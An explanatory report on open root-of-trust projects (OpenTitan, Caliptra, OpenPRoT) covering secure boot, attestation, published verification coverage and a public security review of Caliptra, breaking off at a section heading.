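# Public verification, security audits and bug disclosure in open root-of-trust projects

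## What an open root of trust is and where its flaws can lie

A root of trust is the chip, or the block within a larger chip, whose code runs first when a computer starts. It checks the code that runs next, holds the device's secret keys and produces signed evidence of what the device is running. In an open root of trust, the developers publish the hardware design, the firmware (the low-level software built into the device) or both, so that people outside the manufacturer can read, simulate and test them. Prominent examples are OpenTitan, a family of designs best known for a standalone security chip; Caliptra, a block for building into data-center processors; and OpenPRoT, firmware for the security chip on a server's motherboard. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that OpenTitan chips now ship in commercial Chromebooks.

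### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot keeps unauthorized code from running. It starts with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which can't be changed after the chip is made. The boot ROM finds the next stage of code in memory and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. It then checks a digital signature over that hash, using a public key that the manufacturer has stored in the ROM, fuses or other write-once memory. If the signature is valid, the boot ROM runs that stage, which checks the next one in the same way. Everything after the boot ROM is mutable firmware, meaning signed code that an update can replace.

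OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the boot sequence for Earl Grey, the project's standalone chip. At power-on, memory-protection hardware lets the processor execute only the boot ROM. The ROM first tries whichever of the two stored copies of the next stage, called ROM_EXT, has the higher security version number. It hashes the code together with selected facts about the device, which lets the signer restrict an image to certain chips. The ROM makes the code's memory region executable and jumps to it only after the signatures pass. ROM_EXT then checks the next stage the same way, with different keys. The "Silicon Creator", the company that set up the chip at the factory, signs ROM_EXT, while the current owner signs everything later. A new owner therefore has to trust the creator but none of the previous owners. Earl Grey pairs a conventional signature with SLH-DSA, a scheme meant to withstand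 quantum computers, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*.

Attestation gives a remote party signed evidence of which code a device is running. Each boot stage hashes the next one before running it, and the hash is used to derive the device's keys. OpenTitan and Caliptra both use a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which starts from a Unique Device Secret, a value that should differ on every chip. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, describes the derivation. The boot ROM takes a secret derived from the device secret and combines it with a hash of the first mutable code (FMC, the small stage that follows the ROM) and with the device's security state, such as whether debugging is on. From the resulting secret, the ROM derives a key pair for the FMC and signs a certificate for it. The FMC then combines its own secret with a hash of the runtime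 firmware, which keeps running and serves requests from the rest of the processor, and certifies the resulting key. A verifier follows these certificates back to the manufacturer's. If someone alters either stage, the keys derived from its hash change, and the device can no longer sign with the original ones.

What an attacker gains depends on which check they defeat. Someone who gets past the boot ROM's signature check can run their own code as the first mutable stage and control every check that follows. Attestation may still expose them, because the ROM has hashed their code and given it different keys. Someone who defeats the version check can load older, correctly signed firmware with a flaw the vendor has since fixed.

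An attacker who wants to deceive a remote verifier gains more by controlling the FMC. An attacker who takes over a genuine FMC after the ROM has measured it holds the FMC's key and can certify runtime firmware that the device is not running. An attacker who controls the runtime firmware can use its signing key and its services. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that search root-of-trust code, counts more than 100 commands that make up these services in Caliptra. This damage is limited because the FMC withholds its own secret from the runtime firmware, and repaired runtime firmware has a different hash and so receives a new key.

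Theft of the device secret does the most lasting harm. In its threat analysis, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the thief can compute the device's identity key and build a complete false chain of certificates on it. The manufacturer cannot renew that identity. When the chip arrives, an owner can burn fresh random values into two 16-byte sets of fuses, giving it another identity that an earlier thief cannot compute. This does not help if someone obtains the fuse data later, for instance while the chip is away for repair.

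### Who runs the projects and what they publish

Google has developed OpenTitan with outside partners for about seven years. According to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the British not-for-profit company lowRISC maintains it, and member organizations steer it through a governing board and a technical committee. The public repository contains the register-transfer level (RTL) code that describes the digital circuit, the boot ROM and other firmware, tests and documentation. Google has published figures for how much of the design the tests cover. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first chips, and in March 2026 Google expected to deploy them in its data centers later that year. lowRISC (2026) reported that by July the Earl Grey chip was in mass production and partners were developing a successor, Earl Grey 2, in the same public repository.

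Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD founded Caliptra in October 2022 (Shah, 2022, *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*). The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-center hardware, publishes the major versions of the specification. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, hosts the code. The project's home page (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*) links to separate repositories for the RTL, the firmware and several supporting blocks, each with a public list of issues and security advisories. The maintainers number the RTL, boot ROM, FMC and runtime firmware separately. A product may, for example, run version 1.2 firmware on a 1.0 boot ROM and 1.0 hardware, so a user has to know all of these versions to tell whether a given flaw is present.

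OpenPRoT is software, written in the language Rust, for a platform root of trust, which checks the firmware of a server's other components before they start. It has no chip of its own. In one arrangement described in OpenPRoT's *Introduction*, the root of trust sits on the wires between a component and its flash memory, where it inspects each operation, passes reads through and intercepts writes. The CHIPS Alliance also hosts this project, and the third-party guide *Introduction* dates the project's announcement to October 2025. The source code is public, but the specification is at version 0.5 and still lacks the part on how the root of trust itself withstands and recovers from attack.

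Caliptra's developers are adapting hardware blocks from OpenTitan, according to Google, so a mistake in a shared block could turn up in both designs.

### What stays closed

The published RTL covers only part of a chip. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*, a company that builds on OpenTitan also needs analog circuits, memories and power components from the chip factory, and vendor-specific software, which suppliers typically keep closed. lowRISC gives paying members some further documents and deliverables.

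The analog part is important for security because in Earl Grey it supplies the clocks, the power, the raw random numbers and the sensors for physical tampering. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* documents the signals that pass between this part and the open logic, so a reader can follow what the chip does after a sensor raises an alert. But how reliably the sensor detects a disturbance depends on the closed circuit. Nuvoton also controls whether most of the analog part's countermeasures are on.

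With Caliptra, the largest closed area is the processor around it. An integrator, the company that builds the open design into its own chip, is supposed to use the reference code unmodified. But CHIPS Alliance leaves the factory's components, analog circuits, physical countermeasures, post-manufacture testing and certification outside the specification, and some of the defenses in its threat table depend on them. For example, the table's only mitigation against glitches that corrupt the firmware version in the fuses is environmental monitoring and protection. It lists no mitigation for a surrounding chip that sends Caliptra false measurements of its own boot code.

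OpenPRoT leaves even more to others, including the boot ROM, hardware key derivation and the loading of secrets at the factory. Integrators have to write their own threat analysis for each combination of firmware and chip. All three projects use the Apache 2.0 license, which lets companies keep their additions private.

Outside researchers also have limited access to finished chips. Google writes that users can buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or manufacture it themselves, but lowRISC describes the existing chips as "not open-market parts". Researchers usually begin with a simulator or an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate the design. These reproduce the published logic, but not the analog circuits or physical layout of the chip in a Chromebook.

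### Where a flaw can lie

The place of a flaw decides who is able to find it and who is able to fix it.

| Place | What a finder needs | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Public source code and a simulator | The project, for chips not yet made |
| Boot ROM | Public source code and the project's test tools | The project, for chips not yet made |
| Mutable firmware | Public source code and the project's test tools | The project writes the fix; whoever holds the signing keys releases it |
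| Integration | The integrator's private design, or a finished device | The integrator |
| Physical leakage | A finished chip and laboratory equipment | The chip's designers, mostly in a later version |

RTL flaws include a lock that fails to protect a register and a control circuit that can skip a required state. Boot ROM flaws are ordinary programming mistakes in permanent code. MacDonald and colleagues list one in which Caliptra's ROM checked that the next stage's starting address was in instruction memory, but not that it was inside the verified image. Correcting the ROM helps only chips that have not yet been made. OpenTitan's designers have described a signed ROM patch stored in fuses, but in *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* they advise against relying on it in the field.

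Mutable firmware is larger and changes more often. The same paper lists 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. Only one is in the FMC's own source files, while many are in the runtime. Others are in code that several stages share, where one mistake can end up in both permanent ROM and replaceable firmware.

Integration flaws appear when a correct block receives wrong inputs. The first version of Caliptra, for instance, could not by itself stop someone in the supply chain from submitting a false request for a device's identity certificate, so CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to analyze that step themselves. One component can also prevent an apparent flaw in another. Two Caliptra maintainers rejected one of the AI agents' findings because the hardware blocks an access that the software test had allowed.

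Physical leakage is variation in power use, timing or radiation that reveals a key, and it is not directly visible in the source code. A related danger is fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip with a voltage glitch or a laser to make it skip a step. Researchers can look for missing protections in the code, but they need a real chip to measure how well the protections work, as Fraunhofer AISEC had for its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

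### Security-relevant bugs and missing layers of defense

MacDonald and colleagues count a bug as security-relevant if an attacker's input can violate one of the project's security objectives, or if the code omits a countermeasure that the project's threat model requires. A bug can qualify even if nobody has demonstrated an attack on a real device. A threat model is a document that says what the device protects and against whom. The security objectives are to preserve the integrity of secure boot and of the protection against old firmware, keep keys secret, keep privileges separate, and keep the root of trust's services available.

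The definition covers both directly exploitable flaws and missing layers of defense. An attacker can use a directly exploitable flaw without further help. For example, one Caliptra command failed to check whether its caller had the necessary privilege, so unprivileged software could issue it. A missing layer of defense does harm only if another protection fails or the attacker has an extra capability, usually physical access.

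OpenTitan's firmware includes such a layer. Programs normally store "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, which differ in a single bit, so one well-aimed disturbance can turn a refusal into an approval. OpenTitan's developers instead use the hexadecimal values 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits, so a fault would have to flip all eight to turn one into the other. The firmware also checks some values a second time immediately after a decision. If a programmer forgot one of these checks, the code would still pass ordinary functional tests and resist a purely remote attacker, but it would fall short of OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, which call for defense in depth.

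Whether an omission counts thus depends on the threat model, and the sources do not quite agree on whether countermeasures against physical attacks are required. MacDonald and colleagues read all three projects as requiring them. In the current draft of the Caliptra specification, version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance includes fault injection and power analysis among the attacks in scope but describes countermeasures as a "strong recommendation". A strict reader could therefore leave a missing check out of the tally. MacDonald and colleagues also added availability to the objectives in the projects' own threat models, so they count some denial-of-service bugs that the projects might not have counted.

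Experts disagree about which findings are real bugs even when they share a definition. Two Caliptra maintainers independently judged the same 56 reported findings. One accepted 41 as real bugs and the other accepted 24. Their agreement on a standard measure was −0.04, which is no better than chance. The stricter reviewer gave more weight to whether someone could exploit a bug on its own, and less to missing countermeasures. The researchers checked the 26 disputed findings against the source code and the threat model, then accepted 20 and rejected 6. This suggests that the stricter reading undercounts bugs by the project's own standard, although in five of the six rejections, the reviewer who had rejected the finding had spotted a safeguard that the other had missed.

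The number of flaws found in Caliptra varies widely with the rule for what counts as one. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed 295 changes that developers made between March and late October 2026, and found fixes for 34 security-relevant bugs already present in the March release. Five of these had a CVE, a public vulnerability identifier. Another 22 were security bugs that maintainers had fixed without one, some of them in unfinished features or defense-in-depth checks. The remaining seven were hardening fixes, such as erasing a secret from memory after use. The total is therefore 5, 27 or 34, depending on which categories are included. Counting only CVEs leaves out most of the fixes, but counting all 34 gives a missed erasure the same weight as an authentication bypass.

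## What published test coverage shows

A mistake in RTL costs least to correct before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the chip factory. Engineers look for such mistakes through design verification (DV), which tests, mostly in simulation, whether a circuit description meets its specification. OpenTitan publishes its tests and regular summaries of how many passed and how much of the design they exercised. This data, which chip companies seldom release, lets outsiders check some of the project's claims about quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because coverage figures describe only the code that exists, and a security flaw can be a missing check.

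### From test plan to nightly regression

Verification starts with a test plan, a list of tests that engineers draw up from the features in the specification. According to OpenTitan's guide to verification methods, engineers then build a testbench for each hardware block. The testbench is a simulated environment that feeds inputs to the block and checks its outputs.

Writing every input by hand would take too long, so many tests use constrained random simulation. Engineers define which inputs are legal, and the simulator picks among them at random. A number called the seed determines its choices, so engineers can change the seed to get a new sequence of inputs or reuse it to reproduce a failure. The testbench also contains a model that predicts how the block should behave, and the testbench compares this prediction with the simulated circuit's behavior. For some cryptographic blocks, the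 model is an existing open-source C library, which makes it less likely that the same misreading of a standard ends up in both the design and its test.

Engineers typically write tests for illegal inputs individually, because a model that predicted the right response to every possible error would be very complex. OpenTitan's engineers say they are looking for other ways to find security holes that traditional verification may miss.

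Assertions are rules that must hold throughout a simulation. The simulator checks them as it runs and reports when each failure occurs. For example, one assertion applies to the block that controls whether a chip is in its test, production or repair state. It requires the signal marking the end of initialization to stay on once it comes on. This assertion failed in one of the whole-chip tests that lowRISC ran on 4 August 2026.

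OpenTitan's engineers test at several levels. Tests of a single block run quickly and can reach unusual cases. The processor core, Ibex, has its own testbench. Whole-chip tests are mostly C programs that run on the simulated processor, and they mainly check that the blocks are connected correctly.

A regression reruns the full test suite to quickly catch changes that break something. OpenTitan's engineers run regressions at night and on weekends, and an early version of their guide set a target of 100 seeds for each random test. They rely on commercial simulators, mainly Synopsys's VCS, to decide whether verification is complete. The tests are public, but outsiders need a license for the simulator to reproduce the official coverage figures.

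### What the percentages measure

While the tests run, the simulator records which parts of the design they exercised. OpenTitan reports several percentages, each with its own definition.

| Metric | What has to happen in simulation |
|---|---|
| Line | A line of the RTL runs |
| Branch | The simulation takes each outcome of a decision, such as both the "if" and the "else" |
| Condition | Each combination of the terms in a logical expression occurs |
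| Toggle | A signal changes from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 |
| State machine | A control circuit enters each of its states and makes each transition between them |
| Assertion | The situation that an assertion describes arises, so the simulator really checks the rule |
| Functional | A scenario that engineers listed in advance occurs |

The simulator derives code coverage (line, branch, condition, toggle and state-machine) automatically from the RTL. Functional coverage takes more work because someone has to think of the scenarios, typically ones such as a circuit trying to write to a full buffer.

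OpenTitan illustrates the difference with an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Two tests, with inputs 00 and 11, are enough for 100% code coverage because each input and the output take the values 0 and 1. But an OR gate would give the same outputs for those two tests, so they cannot show which gate the designer built. A functional plan that lists all four pairs of inputs with their expected outputs distinguishes the two gates.

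Functional coverage can also mislead. If a designer adds a second AND gate and combines its output with the first gate's, but nobody updates the verification plan, the old scenarios still give 100% functional coverage while leaving half of the circuit untested. Code coverage reveals the untested half.

### Full coverage with a missing check

Neither kind of coverage reliably reveals that a security check is missing if both the designer and the planner forgot it. The ten-line function below, an invented example, handles a request to sign data with a key stored in the root of trust. The specification allows only privileged software to make this request.

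```
1   status handle_sign(request *req) {
2       if (req->length != DIGEST_SIZE) {
3           return ERR_LENGTH;
4       }
5       key *k = find_key(req->key_id);
6       if (k == NULL) {
7           return ERR_NO_KEY;
8       }
9       return sign(k, req->digest, req->reply);
10  }
```

An engineer writes three tests. The first sends data of the wrong length and runs lines 2 and 3. The second names a key that does not exist and runs lines 2, 5, 6 and 7. The third sends a valid request and reaches line 9. All three pass, and together they run all six lines that contain a statement and take all four outcomes of the two "if" decisions, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. But the function does not check who is calling it, so any program that can reach it can obtain a signature.

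Adding the missing check makes the code secure but lowers its coverage under the same three tests. Suppose the programmer writes the check as an "if" on one line and a "return" on the next. Because all three tests come from privileged software, the new "return" never runs. Line coverage drops to seven lines out of eight, or 87.5%, and branch coverage drops to five outcomes out of six, or 83%.

A functional plan would help if it listed a request from unprivileged software, but the test must also expect the request to be refused. If the test only records that the request occurred, the scenario counts as covered and the flaw remains. The unprivileged Caliptra command described earlier was a mistake of this kind in real firmware. The same mistake can occur in RTL, where the missing part might be a lock on a register.

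### The sign-off stages

OpenTitan's engineers use named stages to record each hardware block's progress. D stands for design, V stands for verification, and an added S marks work on security countermeasures. OpenTitan defines the main stages as follows.

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| D1 | The feature set is final and the block's basic functions work |
| D2 | The design contains every feature in the specification |
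| D2S | The design contains every security countermeasure in the specification |
| D3 | Engineers have fixed the known bugs, cleared or waived the automatic code-checking warnings, and finished optimizing |
| V1 | Reviewers have approved the test plan, basic tests pass and a nightly regression is in place |
| V2 | Engineers have written all planned tests, over 90% of runs pass with multiple seeds, and code and functional coverage reach 90% |
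| V2S | Tests for all security countermeasures exist and pass |
| V3 | Engineers have dealt with all bugs, every test passes with every seed, and code and functional coverage reach 100%, with waivers |

A block's maintainer proposes moving it to a new stage by editing a public text file, and anyone reviewing the change can object. Before final sign-off, the project's technical committee or its appointees review the specification, RTL, test plan and coverage again. If engineers later find a bug, the block goes back to an earlier stage.

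A whole chip's progress also depends on the stages its blocks have reached. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, a template that project leaders may adapt, requires D3 and V2 for every block and for the whole chip at the RTL freeze, after which developers change the code only to fix bugs. Security blocks must also reach V2S. The final release before tape-out requires D3 and V3 throughout. Security countermeasures come before the 90% coverage target because, in the project's experience, adding them can greatly disturb coverage already achieved.

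Some of this evidence is less complete than the stage names suggest. The template calls for D3 and V3 "or equivalent" from suppliers of closed components, and the suppliers can develop those components without outside access. The checklist for the final tape-out decision is confidential by default. Public checklists can also be hard to interpret. In OpenTitan's *OTBN Checklist*, which covers the accelerator for public-key cryptography, the V2 coverage items are marked "Not Started", although lowRISC's published results for April 2026 show 97.03% functional coverage for that block. The engineers may have reset the list for a new version.

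#### What a waiver removes

V3 does not require tests to reach every line, because engineers can grant waivers that exclude items from the coverage calculation. OpenTitan allows waivers for code that no legal input can reach, simulation-only code, unsupported features and parts that another testbench covers. It also allows them for "low risk" items, which are very hard to reach and which the team has agreed not to verify because its resources are limited. A block can therefore have 100% coverage after waivers and still contain logic that no test has exercised.

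The exclusion files are in the repository, and each exclusion should have an explanation and a designer's approval, so an outsider can examine these decisions. If the RTL changes afterwards, engineers have to redo the exclusions and review them again.

Waivers also matter when interpreting the 90% threshold. OpenTitan's guide says that "Getting to 90% coverage via functional tests is easy", but that going higher is difficult, as much of the remaining code may be unreachable.

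#### What a passing security test means

At V2S, the test plan links each countermeasure named in the specification to one or more tests, so a reviewer can spot a countermeasure with no planned test more easily than under a general coverage target. Reviewers cannot use this method to find countermeasures that are missing from the specification itself.

Some tests are only loosely connected to the protections they are meant to cover. lowRISC (2026) published results from 10 March 2026 for AES, the block that performs a widely used form of encryption. One of its countermeasures is masking, which splits secret values into random parts so that power use reveals less about them. Under the test plan, masking counts as tested if a general stress test passes, but that test checks whether the block works correctly, not how much it leaks. The version of the block that the project labels "unmasked"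 passed for key masking in the same way. All 71 security entries for that version passed, although several of them test the protection more directly by injecting simulated faults into control circuits.

### What the public nightly data contain

Google made its main coverage claim in *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), when the developers froze the first chip's RTL. It reported functional and code coverage above 90%, both for individual blocks and for the whole Earl Grey design, and more than 40,000 tests running nightly, with results on a public dashboard. It described this level as at or above that of typical closed-source designs. Google repeated the figures in March 2026 and raised the comparison to "the highest industry standards".

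The threshold is respectable, but some closed-source teams aim higher. Chattar (2020) presented targets from the processor designer Arm that called for 95% line, branch and toggle coverage, an explanation for every remaining gap, and a full regression with no failures. In a discussion of Google's comparison on the forum Hacker News, one commenter who described working on projects that reached 100% for most of the design called OpenTitan's level a decent commercial standard but not the highest. Another, who claimed to have worked on OpenTitan for several years, replied that engineers should waive most of the gaps anyway. Both comments are anonymous, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

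The results lowRISC (2026) published for 20 April 2026 are well below the claim on several measures. The table covers the whole chip and two blocks that are central to security. The key manager derives the chip's secret keys, and the OTP controller manages the one-time-programmable memory, or fuses, where the chip stores its root secrets and settings.

| Metric | Key manager | OTP controller | Whole chip |
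|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 98.72% | 88.67% | 93.91% |
| Branch | 96.07% | 83.22% | 92.32% |
| Toggle | 96.92% | 77.04% | 91.20% |
| State machine | 86.05% | 43.23% | 57.14% |
| Assertion | 97.49% | 94.11% | 97.37% |
| Functional | 68.71% | 66.01% | 47.01% |
| Test runs passing | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 256 of 328 |

lowRISC reported functional coverage for 40 entries, which include the whole chip and count different configurations of a block separately. Line coverage was above 90% in 39 of them, but functional coverage was that high in only 16. The block that computes keyed hashes passed all 28 of its test runs, although the tests reached only 44.07% of its functional coverage plan.

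The number of tests is also far from 40,000. Added together, the April totals come to 1,576 runs, of which 1,438 passed.

### Whether more seeds would close the gap

The nightly regression in April used very few seeds, and lowRISC ran each of the key manager's 30 tests once. A single run usually executes nearly every line of a block but samples only a few of the possible combinations of events. A scenario with a 5% chance of occurring in one random run has a 92% chance of occurring at least once in 50 runs.

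lowRISC has also published a larger regression for the key manager, in which the same 30 tests ran between 5 and 50 times each, for a total of 1,110 runs.

| Key manager | One run per test, April 2026 | Many seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 98.72% | 99.09% |
| State-machine coverage | 86.05% | 97.67% |
| Functional coverage | 68.71% | 91.16% |
| Test runs passing | 30 of 30 | 1,083 of 1,110 |

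Line coverage hardly changed, while functional coverage rose by more than 22 percentage points and passed the 90% threshold. This would be expected if a shortage of seeds caused most of the gap. The two regressions used different versions of the code, so some of the rise may have another cause, but further runs support the same explanation. According to lowRISC, a small nightly regression of the key manager in January 2025 gave 51.82% functional coverage, while a large regression of the key manager in Darjeeling, an OpenTitan design for integration into larger chips, gave 91.23%.

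The larger regression also found failures that a single run per test had missed. A stress test that resets the block at random moments failed in 21 of 50 runs, so a run with a single seed was more likely to pass than fail.

Google's figure of 40,000 tests probably also counts repeated runs of the same tests with different seeds. OpenTitan's home page now describes it as the number of "test runs" in regressions run several times a week. The key manager's large regression had 37 times as many runs as its small one. If the other blocks grew by the same factor, April's 1,248 block-level runs would become about 46,000. This estimate is rough because the number of seeds differs from test to test, but it makes 40,000 plausible as a count of runs rather than of separately written tests.

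The explanation is less certain for the OTP controller. Four of its 30 runs failed, and a test that stops at an error doesn't run its remaining steps. Its line coverage was also below 90%, which is unusual even for a nightly regression with one run per test. More seeds would probably raise its state-machine coverage of 43.23%, but the key manager's results can't be used to estimate by how much.

The whole chip is even further from Google's claim. Its functional coverage was about half of the stated 90%, and 72 of its 328 runs failed. Many of these tests run a fixed program and take hours to simulate, so adding seeds is slow and may change little. Engineers sensibly leave most of the detailed checking to the block-level testbenches, but Google's claim explicitly included the top-level design.

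Missing waivers may also lower the nightly figures. The Hacker News commenter who claimed experience on the project said it was difficult to integrate waiver files reliably. If the nightly calculation omits some waivers, it counts unreachable code as a coverage gap.

The April data also come from the main development branch, while the chip in Chromebooks is based on an earlier, frozen version of the code. Developers are now changing the main branch for a successor chip, and new or modified features often lower coverage until developers update the tests. At an intermediate milestone before the production chip's tape-out, for example, lowRISC required only D2 and V1 for blocks that had changed substantially since the engineering samples. The nightly data therefore don't show what coverage the shipping design had at sign-off. Checking that would require the results for the exact version sent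 to the factory and the waivers in force at the time.

### Who can see why a test failed

A pass rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for the failures. Of the key manager's 27 failed runs in the large regression, 21 came from the stress test with random resets. In those runs, the testbench waited 10,000 clock cycles without finding a suitable moment for a reset, which looks more like a problem with the test than with the circuit. In two others, an expected alert did not appear. In the remaining four, a key or a key-output register held a value that the test disallowed. If the key manager failed to replace a key when it should have, that would be a security problem, but a check that ran at the wrong moment would produce the same error message. An outside reviewer could use the published seed and code version to investigate.

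Access to this level of detail is becoming less certain. OpenTitan's *Available Data* lists a public summary for each block, with the number of tests, the pass rate and the coverage percentages. It lists individual test results, progress against the test plan and the details of each failure as available to members. In June 2026, OpenTitan's older *Design Verification Dashboard* page contained only a notice that the project would rework it.

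Despite the restriction, lowRISC's results for the whole chip on 4 August 2026 were still publicly reachable, with a result for each test and extracts from the error logs. The pass rates were 94.44% for V1 tests, 88.45% for V2, 61.54% for V3 and 100% for V2S. Some of the failures had nothing to do with the hardware, which a summary would leave out. Two tests could not start because the program they needed was no longer in the repository, and six stopped because of a programming error in the simulated debugger.

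Those results also include 30 runs that bear directly on secure boot, and the boot ROM behaved as the tests required in all of them. In 15 runs, covering five settings for testing, development, production and repair, the testbench supplied at least one good copy of ROM_EXT, the code that runs after the boot ROM. In the other 15, it supplied one or more bad copies and no good ones. The chip's overall pass rate does not show that these tests passed while tests of the debug interface failed.

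lowRISC has also continued to run large regressions. In April 2026 it published results from one for the public-key accelerator, which ran the main random test 100 times. All V1 tests passed, and V2 and V2S tests passed in at least about 98% of runs, but V3 tests passed in only 40%. If lowRISC eventually limits such pages to members, outsiders with their own simulator license will still be able to run the tests, but they will have to rediscover failures that lowRISC has already found.

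### Caliptra's dashboards

The CHIPS Alliance publishes separate testing dashboards for Caliptra's software and for VeeR EL2, the open-source processor core inside the Caliptra block. Neither dashboard gives a coverage figure for the assembled hardware.

The difference matters because much of Caliptra's security depends on circuits outside the processor core, including the key store, the cryptographic accelerators and the mailbox through which the surrounding chip sends commands. Tests of the core alone do not exercise these circuits. Software coverage does not show how thoroughly they were tested either, because it counts lines of firmware rather than states of the circuit. OpenTitan's whole-chip figures are low in the nightly data, but they do describe the parts working together.

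Neither dashboard covers the integrator's own design around Caliptra, or the tests that the integrator runs on it.

### What a formal proof adds

Simulation tries only a sample of the possible inputs, however many seeds engineers use. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to try them all. A formal verification tool instead analyzes the logic mathematically. It either proves that a property holds for every input the stated assumptions allow, or produces a sequence of inputs that breaks it. For large circuits, it may run out of time or memory before doing either.

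OpenTitan's engineers use formal verification for some blocks and reuse many of the same assertions in simulation. Formal verification has its own sign-off thresholds. At V2, the tool must prove 90% of the properties, with 90% code coverage and 75% "cone of influence" coverage, which is the share of the logic that can affect at least one property. At V3, all three figures must be 100%, and reviewers must have approved the assumptions. Cone of influence coverage helps to reveal parts of the circuit that have no properties written for them, but logic inside the cone can still have a flaw if the property that would expose it is missing.

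The public repository for Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan, contains a formal proof that compares the processor with a complete description of what its instructions should do. That description is the official model of RISC-V, the open instruction set Ibex follows, written in the specification language Sail. The proof is more ambitious than most formal work on a hardware block, which checks a list of separate properties that engineers thought of.

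The argument works one instruction at a time. The Sail model defines the correct effect of each instruction on the processor's registers and on memory. The formal tool starts from any permitted state in which Ibex and the model agree, and checks that they still agree after the next instruction. If they also agree at the start, they agree after every instruction of every program. Ibex therefore makes the same reads and writes to memory, in the same order, as the specification requires. Random simulation cannot establish this, because it would have to try every program.

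Proving that the processor matches a model of the RISC-V specification makes some flaws much less likely, such as an instruction that gives a wrong result only after an unusual sequence of earlier instructions. It also partly answers the objection that coverage metrics cannot reveal missing code. If a designer forgot a permission check that the specification requires, the processor would not match the model, and the proof would fail.

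The proof uses the Sail model as its specification, so if the model is wrong, a processor that matches it is wrong in the same way. The proof also depends on the memory connected to Ibex following the agreed rules for answering requests. The comparison covers what the processor reads and writes but not how long it takes, so a program's running time could still reveal a secret.

OpenTitan's processor has protections that the RISC-V specification does not mention. One is a second copy of the core that repeats the first one's work, so the chip can raise an alert if a disturbance makes the two differ. Proving that a single core executes instructions correctly does not show that this comparison works, or that an attacker with a laser cannot defeat it.

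Most of the root of trust also lies outside Ibex. The proof does not cover the key manager, the OTP controller or the connections between them, where the April nightly figures were weakest. It does not cover the firmware either. Even with a perfect proof, the processor would run the signing function above as written and return a signature to any program that requested one.

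## Commissioned security reviews

Chip companies hire outside specialists to read code line by line, usually for a set number of days and with agreed questions to answer. Someone reading this way has a good chance of noticing, for example, that a signing function never checks who is calling it. The full report of such a review usually stays confidential, but the security consultancy NCC Group's 2023 report on Caliptra is public. The 71-page *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes what the reviewers read, what they found and how the developers responded.

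### NCC Group's review of Caliptra

Microsoft, one of Caliptra's founding companies, hired NCC Group for the review and set its objectives. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it between 16 August and 14 September 2023, with two colleagues in support. They mainly read the public source code, but for some findings they also examined the compiled machine code or ran small test programs. The review covered the boot ROM, FMC and runtime firmware of Caliptra 0.9. One finding concerned example code for libcaliptra, a library for software that sends commands to Caliptra. Microsoft did not explicitly put the RTL in scope, but the reviewers consulted it as needed. They also briefly checked the elliptic-curve signature circuit, which secure boot depends on.

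Most of Microsoft's nine objectives concerned the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), the part of the runtime firmware that gives other software on the chip its own attestation keys. For example, the reviewers had to determine whether an attacker could remove a measurement unnoticed or corrupt the DPE's records. They also looked for ways to bypass the firmware check and assessed the defenses against fault injection.

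| Component | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPE | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Boot ROM | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Drivers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| FMC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| General | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| libcaliptra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 26 |

The reviewers rated none of the 26 findings critical. Half are informational, meaning that they pose no immediate threat, including a comment that mixed up a function's input and output. The announcement, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), nevertheless calls all 26 "vulnerabilities". The DPE has the most findings, but Microsoft had also directed most of the attention there, so the table does not show that the other components had fewer flaws.

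#### Running code that the ROM had not checked

The high-rated finding in the boot ROM was a way to run unsigned firmware. When Caliptra starts, the surrounding chip places the firmware in shared memory, and the ROM compares the firmware's hash with a signed list. In version 0.9, the ROM computed the hash on an accelerator that the surrounding chip could also use. A lock was supposed to prevent both from using it at once.

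To find out whether it held the lock, the ROM read two registers, one after the other. The first showed whether anyone held the lock, and the second showed whether the surrounding chip did. If someone held it and the surrounding chip did not, the ROM treated the lock as its own. An attacker in control of the surrounding chip could exploit the gap between the two reads:

1. The chip takes the lock, so the first read shows that someone holds it.
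2. The chip releases the lock before the second read, which therefore shows that the chip does not hold it.
3. The ROM proceeds as if it had the lock, and the chip takes the lock back.
4. The chip makes the accelerator hash a clean copy of the firmware, which the attacker has moved to another part of the shared memory.
5. The ROM reads this hash, finds that it matches the signed list, and runs the malicious code that the attacker put in the clean copy's original place.

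This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. The attack needs precise timing, so the reviewers rated it moderately difficult to exploit. It was possible because the ROM, which held the lock at startup, mistakenly released it after each of eight hash calculations when it could have kept it until the end.

The developers moved firmware checking to a second hash circuit that the surrounding chip cannot reach. They could still make this change because the ROM was not yet final. CHIPS Alliance dates the Caliptra 1.0 release to February 2024, four months after the review ended.

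#### Keys that changed between two commands

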